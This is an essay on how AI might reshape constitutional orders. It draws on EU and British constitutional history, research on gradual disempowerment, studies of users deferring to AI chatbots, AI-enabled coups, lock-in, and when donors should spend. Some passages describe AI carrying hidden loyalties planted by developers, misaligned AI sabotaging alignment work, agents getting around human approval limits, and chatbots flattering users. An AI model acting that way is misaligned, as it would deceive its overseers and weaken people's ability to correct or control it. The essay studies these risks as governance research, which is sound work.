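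In "The Transformation of Europe" (1991), the law professor Joseph Weiler explained why governments accepted the court's rulings. During the 1960s the court made it harder for a government to ignore Community laws it disliked. In 1966, after a French boycott, the governments settled on an informal arrangement that in practice let each of them veto any new law affecting its vital interests. Governments could accept that Community law was binding because they had this veto. The Single European Act, in force from 1987, then introduced majority voting on much of the common market, so a country could be outvoted on a law that its own courts would enforce against it. Each step had been acceptable on its own, but on Weiler's account nobody had debated the combination in advance.

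National courts were slow to accept primacy. France's highest administrative court did not give Community law priority over later French statutes until 1989. It is hard to say when Europe got a supreme law, because the European Court of Justice claimed primacy in 1964 but national courts accepted it at different times.

### The constitution that voters rejected

European leaders eventually tried an explicit founding. A convention under the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wrote a draft in 2002 and 2003, and 25 governments signed the Treaty establishing a Constitution for Europe in Rome on 29 October 2004. Every member had to ratify it. Spanish voters approved it by a large margin, but about 55% of French voters rejected it on 29 May 2005, on a turnout of 69%, and about 62% of Dutch voters did so three days later, on a turnout of 63%.

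After two years of hesitation the governments agreed to abandon the "constitutional concept" and amend the existing treaties instead. They signed the resulting Lisbon Treaty in December 2007.

| In the 2004 constitution | In the Lisbon Treaty |
|---|---|
| One text to replace the earlier treaties | Dropped: amendments to the earlier treaties |
| The name "constitution", and articles on the flag and anthem | Dropped |
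| An article stating the primacy of EU law | Moved to an attached declaration that recalls the court's case law |
| The Charter of Fundamental Rights, in full | Binding through a cross-reference |
| Most laws need 55% of states with 65% of the population | Kept, but delayed to 2014 |
| A long-term president of the European Council | Kept |
| A foreign minister | Kept, with the title High Representative |
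| A procedure for leaving the Union | Kept, as Article 50 |

Giscard d'Estaing wrote in 2007 that his convention's institutional proposals were all still in the Lisbon Treaty, but in a different order. France and the Netherlands ratified the treaty through their parliaments, and only Ireland held a referendum. Irish voters rejected it in June 2008. They approved it in October 2009, after other governments had given Ireland guarantees on subjects such as tax and neutrality, and it came into force that December.

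The Lisbon Treaty kept most of the content of the Constitutional Treaty, which had seemed finished after French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. Many people said this ignored the voters, which isn't entirely fair, because some had objected partly to the name "constitution", which was dropped, and the French had since elected Nicolas Sarkozy, who said during his campaign that he would ratify a smaller treaty through parliament. The primacy of EU law over national law also survived, because the European Court of Justice had established it 40 years before anybody voted on an article about it.

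### Were there founding acts after all?

A sceptic could say that both orders rest on explicit acts and that everything afterwards was detail. Parliament adopted the Bill of Rights in 1689, after James II had fled, and it barred the monarch from suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament's consent. Even Asquith, who argued from usage in 1909, conceded that the Bill of Rights and similar statutes secure many British rights, and the Supreme Court cited the Bill in 2017 as a further reason not to rule on the Sewel convention. The Treaty of Rome has an even stronger claim to be a founding act, since it has a date and signatures and created the court. Without its procedure for references from national judges, neither *Van Gend en Loos* nor *Costa* could have reached Luxembourg.

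This objection is partly right. The founding texts determined who could change the rules later, but not how those people would use that power. The Bill of Rights does not specify whether the Lords or the Commons should prevail, and three of the six governments that signed the Treaty of Rome were surprised by what it turned out to mean. Anyone who wanted to influence European law after 1957 would have done better to study the reference procedure than the treaty's ambitious preamble.

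National courts still dispute the Court of Justice's claim that EU law has primacy over national law. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepts primacy only within the powers that Germany has transferred. In May 2020 it declared that the Court of Justice had overstepped those powers in approving the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The German government and parliament found a way to satisfy the judges, and the purchases continued. In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which critics said the governing party had packed, held that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution. So primacy is well established in everyday cases, but it isn't locked in, because national courts have kept the ability to refuse it.

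### What carries over to AI

The Court of Justice gained power by interpreting a text that others had written. Hadshar and MacAskill's argument about AI constitutions also depends on interpretation, since someone must have the final say when the text is unclear. The European record suggests that those who write such a text can lose control of its meaning within a few years, even when they object at the time. Negotiators of a treaty on AGI should therefore probably spend as much effort on who interprets it, and who can overrule the interpreter, as on its principles.

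Conventions look like a weaker support. They worked in Britain because the people bound by them expected to need each other's restraint later. Cranborne's peers held back in 1945 knowing that a Labour majority could cut their powers again, and in 1948 he warned that a second chamber which abused its delaying power "would sign its own death warrant". Trump and Xi reportedly reached a similar unwritten understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. It is so far untested, and a government or company with a decisive lead in AI would have little to fear from breaking such a rule. The Sewel convention, which held for about two decades and gave way over Brexit, is a better guide than the royal veto to how well an AI convention might hold when the stakes rise.

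Constitutional change after AGI could also be much faster. Britain took 40 years to go from the rejected budget to the second Parliament Act, and Europe took 46 to go from *Van Gend en Loos* to Lisbon. At ten times the normal speed, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider possible, either would take about four or five years. Elections and referendums would not speed up to match. Asquith needed two elections to defeat the Lords, and the French and Dutch referendums came about three years after the drafting convention first met. At ten times the speed, those three years would hold thirty years' worth of change, so a proposal could be out of date before anyone voted on it.

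Those who resisted also had the means to do so. The German judges could threaten to take the Bundesbank out of a bond programme, and French voters could stop a treaty that their president had signed. Britain could leave the EU altogether, and did so on 31 January 2020 after 47 years, using the exit procedure that had first appeared in the rejected constitution. Leaving was slow and expensive, but Britain still had its own civil service, courts, army and currency, so it could run itself the next day. A country that had handed its administration to AI systems it did not control, whether over 47 years or five, might have the same legal right to leave but no practical means of using it.

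## Gradual disempowerment: losing control with no deciding act

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its civilisation even if AI improved only in small steps, AI systems never coordinated to seize power, and no person or government decided on the change. Britain could govern itself after leaving the European Union because it had kept its own officials, courts and army. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could leave people everywhere without a similar capacity to govern themselves.

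"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and enough public consent to govern. Laws, elections and goodwill also keep institutions on people's side, but this dependence works without anyone enforcing it. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and no one knows how well laws, elections and goodwill would protect people then.

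### The economy, culture and the state

In the economy, companies would first replace workers with AI, then the people who decide what to buy, build and finance. Wages let people influence what the economy produces, because companies make what customers can pay for. As people direct a smaller share of spending, production follows their needs less closely. A data centre that outbids a town's households for electricity would be a small example.

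In the past, an idea that persuaded its followers to stop working or raising children tended to die out with them. AI systems can go on producing and spreading such an idea however much it harms the people who believe it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who disagrees with much of the gradual disempowerment argument, calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. AI would also supply more of the friendship and advice that shape people's opinions.

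A government that relies on AI for its revenue, army and offices has less to fear from a strike or a mutiny. Officials might also come to see human judgment as slow or as a security risk. Elections could continue while AI systems wrote the laws, applied them and advised the politicians who voted on them.

Each of these changes would make the others harder to correct. Voters who wanted to tax AI companies more heavily would have to organise through media that those companies might run, and rely on a civil service that used the companies' software. People in a culture that admired efficiency might not see why anyone should object. Kulveit and colleagues treat this feedback as central, and it explains why a remedy for one area, such as a basic income, might not be enough.

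### A state that lives off five companies

Suppose a country with five AI companies of equal size raises $100 billion a year in taxes. AI then takes over most of the work, while total revenue stays the same.

| Source of revenue | Before, $ billion | After, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 60 | 10 |
| Sales taxes | 25 | 15 |
| Taxes on other companies | 14 | 10 |
| Taxes on the five AI companies | 1 | 65 |

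Before the change, the treasury would lose about $6 billion in wage taxes if a tenth of the workforce went on strike for a year, and $0.2 billion if one AI company left. Afterwards, it would lose $1 billion from the strike and $13 billion from the company's departure. The government now has far more reason to listen to the company than to the strikers, even though it has not become greedier or less democratic.

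The finance ministry might start by showing the five companies its tax proposals in advance. A few budgets later it cuts adult education, because better-trained workers no longer bring in much revenue. It hires one of the companies to run the tax office, which saves money, and stops replacing human tax inspectors who retire. Then a new government wins an election after promising to double the tax on AI. Nobody in the ministry can estimate the effects without the companies' own models, and the companies warn that they will build their next data centres abroad. The government settles for a small increase, even though everyone has obeyed the law and officials have counted the votes correctly.

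The government might do better than this, because data centres are hard to move and five companies are easier to tax than millions of workers. Oil is a partial parallel. Many governments that live on oil answer much less to their citizens than Norway's does, and some writers call the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse". Norway was an established democracy before companies found large reserves there in 1969, and it has taxed those companies heavily ever since. Its case suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal.

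### Competition, silence and a point of no return

The argument depends on competition punishing those who keep people in charge. A bank whose staff take two days to approve a loan will lose customers to one whose AI takes two seconds. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI agents, describe this pressure on a small scale. One said that without AI tools "we will be behind", because others were using them. The pressure is much weaker on institutions without rivals, such as a supreme court, which loses no business by taking six months to decide a case.

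Gradual disempowerment also requires that nothing obviously alarms people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that each decision to delegate could be reasonable while together they weakened the institutions people use to challenge decisions. People could even be numerous and prosperous throughout, so the usual warning signs, such as hunger or falling incomes, might never appear.

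The hardest condition to establish is that reversal eventually becomes impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. This test is useful because it distinguishes disempowerment from extensive delegation. A society that let AI run nearly everything would not be disempowered if it could still take back control.

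*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to explain how a gradual loss of control could become irreversible. In its account, AI systems that filter information by how much attention it attracts lead governments to chase visible crises and neglect slow problems. Each emergency uses up money and expertise that would otherwise have gone into prevention. Once the state's capacity falls below a critical level, rebuilding it means taking resources from AI systems that work better, which no sensible agency would choose to do. Meanwhile, those systems go on pursuing the values their designers gave them in, say, 2026, and people no longer have the skills to change them.

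Sahoo models this process with a set of linked equations. In his simulation, human capacity reaches the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. This takes 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions and important but unexciting problems are guaranteed a minimum of attention. He concludes that such measures delay the outcome without changing it.

The simulation's numbers deserve little weight, because it assumes that there is a level below which recovery is infeasible, and Sahoo doesn't fit the equations to the record of any real institution in his main text. Real institutions do sometimes recover. Britain had very few trade negotiators when it voted to leave the EU in 2016, since the EU had negotiated on its behalf for over 40 years, but it recruited several hundred trade policy staff within a few years. It could hire people from countries that had kept the skill, which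 would not be possible if every country lost it at once. The claim about frozen values also looks too strong, at least for now, because developers often replace their models and sometimes rewrite the principles behind them.

As remedies, he proposes constitutionally protected budgets for prevention, some decisions that only people may make, and barriers that stop economic power from buying political influence. But governments would need considerable capacity to adopt and defend these rules, and he has argued that ordinary safeguards fail because that capacity disappears. The remedies might still work if governments adopted them early. The paper's most useful contribution is the idea of measuring whether public bodies are losing the staff who could do the work without AI.

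### Owners, voters and honest advisers

Davidson's main objection is that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income from their work goes to those human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, developers can make more of them so easily that their pay might fall to the cost of running them. Even if their pay stayed higher, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the money to people. Human customers would also still decide which books, films and AI companions sold.

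Defenders of the argument answer that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or benefits has no other income if those payments stop. People can also keep formal ownership after they lose real control. Britain's tax authority, for example, is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the King has no say in how the government spends the money. The defenders add that culture shapes what customers want, so whoever produces most of the culture influences demand.

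Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II lost his throne, before their successors accepted a smaller role. Because these events were violent and very visible, the history of the Crown is better evidence that rulers can keep a title without power than that they can lose power without noticing.

Davidson also asks how the most powerful people could fail to see what was coming. A few dozen people lead the governments and companies that matter most. If developers have solved alignment, those leaders could ask truthful, superintelligent advisers whether their present course would end badly. They could then cooperate, since there are few of them and they deal with each other repeatedly. He guesses that a future in which all people lose power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.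 (He calls his notes "very rough".)

But the leaders might agree that a race was dangerous and still fail to agree on how to share the gains from stopping it. Some might accept a bargain that made them rich for a century and left their AI in charge afterwards. A government's AI might also serve the institution rather than its nominal head. If it served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship, which is a different problem but also a worrying one.

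Davidson thinks the argument works best with slightly misaligned AI, which does not seek power but does not fully represent people's interests. He doubts that AI would stay this way, because millions of AI systems could spend years working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. They would probably either fix the remaining faults or turn out to be sabotaging the work, in which case the danger is an ordinary AI takeover.

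He then tries to make the best case against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, and people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. Truthful AI is for sale, but most people don't want it. This scenario undercuts his own point about advisers, since an honest adviser is only useful to someone who will listen. Researchers can already test its prediction about what users like.

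### Are decisions moving from people to AI?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on the consumer version of Claude. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used a tool that summarises and groups conversations so that researchers don't have to read them. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand moral judgments to the AI, or act against their own values.

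Severe cases were rare. Potential for severely distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or at most 1,500 of the sample. In some cases, users asked for complete romantic messages and advice on when to send them, and appeared to send the text unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them a thumbs-up more often than average. Even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured the more disempowering answers. Both findings support Davidson's scenario about honest advice, although a thumbs-up shows only what someone liked at that moment.

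Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had left feedback. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially after May 2025. They do not know why. Different people may have been leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. The study covers individual chats, and the ones that worried the researchers were mostly about private life. They couldn't see what most users did afterward. The study provides almost no evidence on whether companies or governments are handing decisions over to AI.

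*Looks Fine to Me*, a study of how people supervise AI at work, found that participants checked its output less carefully when they were short of time, the stakes seemed low or they trusted the system. Some did this deliberately to save effort, and others noticed only afterwards. How much people interacted with the AI was a poor guide to how well they supervised it. Officers who have to approve a machine's recommendations could become less careful in the same way.

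*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews other studies with similar results. Experienced software developers treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed automated tests. Other users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. These shortcuts are often sensible, and people used them with human colleagues long before AI, but they matter more when an agent produces work faster than anyone can read it.

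There is decent evidence that people often approve AI work without checking it properly, but little direct evidence that institutions have lost the ability to overrule AI. Expert opinion doesn't supply that evidence. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent estimated a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 5% with modest precautions, citing gradual disempowerment and locked-in values, but this is a personal judgment, not a measurement.

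AI companies could provide better evidence about themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that they disclose which decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model internally or shutting down an agent. They would also report when agents got around these limits. To test whether human approval is a real check, a company could mix deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and publish how many its staff rejected. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. If staff rejected 95% of the flawed proposals one year and 60% the next, outsiders would have a fairly clear sign of drift.

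### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like Kulveit's include feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that restrains it, such as people organising, striking and rioting. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. Jedlička also expects the US, the EU and China to adopt AI in different ways, so he thinks a uniform worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

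The objection has force, because voters have already started to react, and many had AI in mind when they voted in November 2026. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effects were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and incomes depend on the industry. In the invented country above, pensioners whose benefits came from taxes on AI companies might well join it. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues assume that an AI-run security apparatus would keep any revolution in check. If they are right, a protest movement would have to succeed before the police no longer needed human officers.

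He suggests that the biggest disruption, which he calls a "social singularity", might come before AGI, because people expect it to arrive soon. Disruption on that scale might force governments to write new rules, so gradual drift could end in a founding.

atb, whose 2025 series called AI a constitutional moment, mentions one advantage of rapid change in a footnote. People see the harm all at once and may be pushed to act, whereas they get used to harm that builds up slowly. But rapid change also leaves them much less time to think carefully about what should replace the old rules.

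Davidson draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Because gradual disempowerment would be slow, he thinks people will understand it much better once it has started and could use powerful AI to help them respond, so most of the work can wait. His advice makes sense only if people can still respond by the time they understand the problem. The House of Lords is a warning because voters hardly reacted to each bill it wrecked, and acted only after something as dramatic as its rejection of the budget. A government that gave up control slowly and without open confrontation might never provide such an event.

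### A coup with a date but no charter

Power could also change hands suddenly without anyone announcing new rules. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a few people, such as a head of state or the leaders of an AI company, could use AI to seize control of a country. AI could replace the soldiers and officials that coups have traditionally needed, and it would not hesitate unless trained to.

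They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally rather than the law. Developers could give AI systems loyalties that stay hidden until the systems are in use throughout the state. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

Davidson thinks a slower concentration of power among owners and officials is the most convincing version of Kulveit's argument. The three outcomes differ in who ends up in control and in how easily anyone could tell when the change happened.

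| | Gradual disempowerment | Gradual concentration of power | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ends up in control | No human | A small number of owners and officials | One person or a small group |
| Does anyone intend it? | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Can people date it? | No | Probably not | Yes, though perhaps only afterwards |
| Most useful protection | People who can still do the work and overrule AI | Taxes, votes and widely shared ownership | Audits for hidden loyalties, and AI that refuses illegal orders |

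Even a coup might be hard to date. The plotters could leave the constitution, the courts and the parliament formally in place, as many authoritarian rulers have done. If they relied on secret loyalties built into the army's AI, the coup would become visible on the day the AI ignored an order from parliament. Someone would have built in those loyalties earlier, perhaps by years, and an AI that helped to train its successors could pass them on.

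Gradual dependence on AI would also make a coup easier. A plotter has to persuade or intimidate many of the soldiers in an army of 100,000, but if the army relies on a few AI systems, he may only need to control the people who can change those systems' instructions. The army could reach that point through purchases that were each lawful, sensible and fully debated in the budget committee.

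## Finding the decisive moment and choosing when to act

If an army can become easy to seize through years of ordinary purchases, the day of the coup is a poor time to start preventing it. People who look for the decisive moment in such a story can mean any of three dates:

- the date of the formal act, when someone signs the charter or announces the new rules
- the date after which the outcome was very likely
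- the date when effort had the most effect

Suppose three countries sign a charter in year 6 that lets the largest of them, Arvel, appoint the head of a joint AI authority. The other two had moved their tax and benefit systems onto Arvel's data centres in year 4, so they could hardly refuse. In year 2, an official in one of them was writing the technical requirements for the move. A few experts could have persuaded her to insist that the systems also run on another provider's hardware, and her country would have kept its bargaining power. A well-funded campaign at the signing would have come four years after that opportunity.

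The order of the three dates can vary. The Treaty of Rome came before the court rulings that gave it much of its meaning. If delegates arrive at a convention evenly split and unprepared, all three dates may fall in its last week. The formal date can be looked up, but finding the other two requires judging what would otherwise have happened, and the best date to act also depends on who is acting.

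### Is this the hinge of history?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He argued that humanity's powers were growing so fast that the next few centuries would be its most dangerous and decisive. To make the claim testable, MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, measures how influential a time is by the expected good that someone living then could do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. On this measure, the hinge claim means that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

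This is close to asking when effort has the most effect, but MacAskill's measure also accounts for what people know. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time but not an influential one. Access also matters, since the quality of today's best opportunities makes no difference to the choices of a farmer in the Central African Republic who can't reach them.

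MacAskill thinks it quite unlikely that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, and everyone is equally likely to be among the million most influential, the chance for someone alive now is one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, we would need evidence that is about 10 million times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. For a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for significance, the ratio is about three. The arguments about AI and extinction are informal, and MacAskill suspects that people who find them convincing have probably made a mistake.

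He gives the example of Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si is a slightly awkward example of exaggeration, because although the Qin dynasty collapsed about 15 years after unifying China in 221 BC, China kept an imperial system, with interruptions, until 1912.

MacAskill thinks the best argument on the other side is that today's economic growth can't last. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. So we live in an unusual period, and critical inventions are more likely to arrive while technology is changing fast. But this doesn't distinguish the present century from the next few.

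Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's version of the claim differs from Parfit's. Parfit thought humanity might not survive, whereas MacAskill's version assumes a vast future, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction. Allowing for a short future changes the probability of being unusually influential. If there is a 10% chance that the current generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people is at least 10% of one in 7,700, or about one in 77,000.

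Mogensen is right, but the correction helps less than it seems to. Getting from one in 77,000 to one in ten would still take evidence with a Bayes factor of more than 8,000. The improvement also comes entirely from futures in which nobody lives after us, so it is relevant to preventing extinction but of little use for predicting when a surviving world will settle its rules.

MacAskill also argues that influence has grown over time. Educated Europeans in 1600 believed in werewolves and thought slavery was natural, so they would have done better to pass their money on to us. People in the future will probably know more than we do. If you have a 60% chance of spending a sum well and a successor has an 80% chance, passing the money on is worth losing as much as a fifth of what a good decision would achieve.

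But the successor must also still be able to act. If there is a one in four chance that no one will be able to influence the rules by then, the successor's 80% falls to 60% and the advantage disappears.

Mogensen doubts that the historical trend favours saving. Spending may achieve more than it used to, but if investing has improved just as much, we can't tell from the trend which to choose now. He also finds the line between spending and saving unclear. Paying lawyers today to write clauses for a convention that may not meet for ten years could count as either.

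A foundation that funds AI governance and expects to spend its money within 30 years needs to compare those years with each other, not with all of human history. If all 30 start out equally likely to be the best time to spend, each has about a 3% chance, and fairly ordinary evidence, such as a scheduled summit or a contract up for renewal, can raise that chance a lot. MacAskill accepts that what matters in practice is how today compares with the times to which we can pass on resources.

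### Saving for a later moment

The economist Philip Trammell has developed the case for patient philanthropy, which means investing now in order to give more later. In MacAskill's example, a fund earning a real return of 5% a year would be 17,000 times as large after 200 years. If that return is one percentage point higher than the growth rate of the world economy, the fund's share of the economy would grow sevenfold over the same period. In Trammell's basic model, the good that a donor does at a given time depends on how much she spends, how quickly extra spending becomes less effective, and how good the opportunities are, which is what MacAskill calls "influentialness".

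The best time to spend also depends on other donors. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) studies donors who fund the same public good but differ in how much they discount benefits merely for coming later. He finds that patient donors often invest all their money for long periods, and that in the simplest cases they spend nothing early on while impatient donors spend nothing later. If impatient donors will pay for the present anyway, a patient donor can add more by funding the years they neglect.

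This logic applies poorly to AI governance, because the people spending money early often want different rules. If a company pays lobbyists to shape a standard contract while a foundation lets its money grow, the company's spending doesn't save the foundation any money.

A donor who waits also runs other risks. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good* mentions that humanity might destroy itself first, or that everyone might become so rich that the gift achieves little. A fund meant to influence the order after AGI has a further problem because it relies on the present order to protect its money until then.

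The donor must also recognise the right moment while it lasts. If the rules change through contract terms, there may be no announcement, or it may come after the best time to act, as it did for the campaigner at Arvel's signing. The donor then needs access, which money doesn't guarantee. A convention might admit only government delegates, and a private foundation would need to have made its contacts years earlier.

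Compounding also takes time. The 5% return that multiplies a fund by 17,000 in 200 years multiplies it by only 1.28 in five. If AGI leads to settled rules within a decade or so, investment returns add little, and the case for waiting depends almost entirely on finding a better moment to act.

A somewhat longer wait could still help. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Planners should consider how likely each scenario is and how much their effort could achieve in it. Later dates leave more time to recruit people, understand the problem and build up money.

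MacAskill and Taylor conclude that work on how well the future goes without an AI takeover probably has the most effect if full automation is ten or more years away. This work includes most questions about who governs. Their main reason is that a takeover is less likely on that timeline. They are unsure whether the work itself would also achieve more.

### Why the next settlement could be the last

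Waiting is only worthwhile if there will still be something to influence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They start with why past governments failed. Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Other regimes fell to rebellions, or changed when their leaders died or when new technologies such as the printing press spread new ideas.

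An institution that relied on AGI might escape all of these. AI systems don't age, and if they are reliably aligned they won't rebel. A government with no foreign rivals can't lose a foreign war, and technology would eventually stop producing surprises because people would have invented nearly everything that matters.

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then give that AGI authority over the AI systems that serve as police and soldiers. It would store copies of the AGI in several places. Whenever a working copy might have drifted, officials could load the original and ask it to check. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. Two countries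 could enforce a treaty similarly if each could verify how the other's military AI had been trained.

This would prevent most of the ways rules have gradually changed in the past. The Court of Justice had room to interpret the Treaty of Rome because its signatories could not settle every new case themselves. Officials who had to consult a perfect record of the founders' intentions would be far less able to reinterpret existing rules, which Mahoney and Thelen call conversion.

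Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such institutions are feasible, and they assume that the alignment problem is solved. They admit they cannot rule out every way an AI's values might shift. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth for millions of years and accepts complete stagnation. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible, and would defend a probability of at least 20%.

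The blog Cold Takes has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but its post *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the case and describes the blog's earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Longer lives alone would therefore not entrench many regimes, and the argument for lock-in depends much more on loyal AI.

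Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes, so lock-in need not preserve a detailed set of rules. Such an arrangement might be the best thing a founding could lock in, though the founders would still have to decide who gets to vote.

Lock-in also doesn't need a single act. MacAskill imagines a world government that can expect to stay in power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The outcome could therefore become very likely well before anyone has the technology to make an institution permanent, and he thinks it may already be possible to reach this point.

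MacAskill expects the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier chapter, where he called it "an astonishing claim" that nearly everything important for the fate of the universe happens around now. He could hold both views if events this century settle a great deal but most people alive have little influence over them. That would be the worst case for a patient donor, who would face a deadline she can't see and may be able to do little about.

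### A choice with invented numbers

Suppose a donor has 100 units of money and effort to spend on influencing how the world is governed after AGI. She expects either a founding in year 5 or continued drift. All the numbers in this example are invented. Effects are measured in the percentage points that her 100 units would add to the chance of a good outcome, and half the units would add half as much.

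| | Founding in year 5 | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Spend everything now | 2 | 5 |
| Hold everything until year 5 | 10 | 1.64 |
| Hold everything, with an even chance of missing the founding | 5 | 1.64 |

Under gradual drift, the effect of effort falls by 20% a year as contracts and habits become established, from 5 points now to 1.64 in five years. In a founding, effort has the most effect when the delegates meet.

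Let p be the probability of a founding. Spending now is worth 2p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 3p. Holding is worth 10p + 1.64(1 − p), or 1.64 + 8.36p. The two are equal when 3.36 = 11.36p, so holding is worth more if p is above about 30%.

This assumes that she will certainly notice the founding and be able to influence it. If there is only a 50% chance of both, and units held back for a founding she misses achieve nothing, holding is worth 5 points on average in a founding instead of 10. The break-even condition becomes 3.36 = 6.36p, so waiting is better only if p is above about 53%.

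At a 40% chance of a founding, she should wait if she is sure she could notice and influence it (4.98 points, against 3.8 for spending now). If she has only an even chance of doing so, she should spend now (3.8 points, against 2.98 for waiting). The two cases differ only in her estimate of her own position. If her chance of noticing and influencing the founding is one in five or less, waiting is no better than spending now even when a founding is certain, because waiting yields at most 2 points (a fifth of 10) and spending now also yields 2.

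A donor will choose a high p if they expect something like MacAskill's convention or the Intelsat conferences, and a low p if they expect more of what happened in the Pentagon-Anthropic dispute and in Britain and the European Union, or the gradual disempowerment Kulveit describes. The AGI clause and the first AGI project could support either view.

She can change her decision later. If she learned in year 2 that no founding was coming, she could spend everything then, when it would still be worth 3.2 points. If her access were certain, waiting would then be better whenever p was above about 18%. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger when governments announce a founding years ahead, and a donor who waits should set a date for reconsidering.

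### What the example leaves out

The example ignores investment returns. At 5% a year, her 100 units would grow to about 128. If access were certain, the threshold would then fall from 30% to 21%, assuming the extra units were as useful as the rest.

The first few units usually buy the best opportunities, so half the money probably achieves more than half the effect. Suppose the effect grows with the square root of spending, and the effects of early and late spending add up. If the chance of a founding is 40% and she is sure of access, the best plan is to spend about 37 units now and hold 63. If she has only an even chance of access, the best plan is to spend about 62 now and hold 38. Under these assumptions, uncertainty about recognising the moment shifts about a quarter of her budget, whereas before it reversed the whole decision.

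Even very patient donors seem to accept some version of this. In *“Patient vs urgent longtermism” has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, Cotton-Barratt (2020) quotes Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, who guessed that such donors might give half a percent of their funds rather than 4%. Waiting can also mean missing the best opportunities. A commenter on *A simple case for patient philanthropy* points out that if other donors fully fund the best charities within, say, five years, a donor who waits loses the chance to support them earlier. In AI governance, a company might hire the few lawyers who understand a subject before the foundation does.

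Some work is useful under both a founding and drift. Lawyers who can spot an important clause in a procurement contract can also draft treaties, including the texts MacAskill expects people to prepare before his convention. Suppose that spending 20 units on such people now raises the donor's chance of noticing and influencing a founding from 50% to 80% and adds 1 point under drift.

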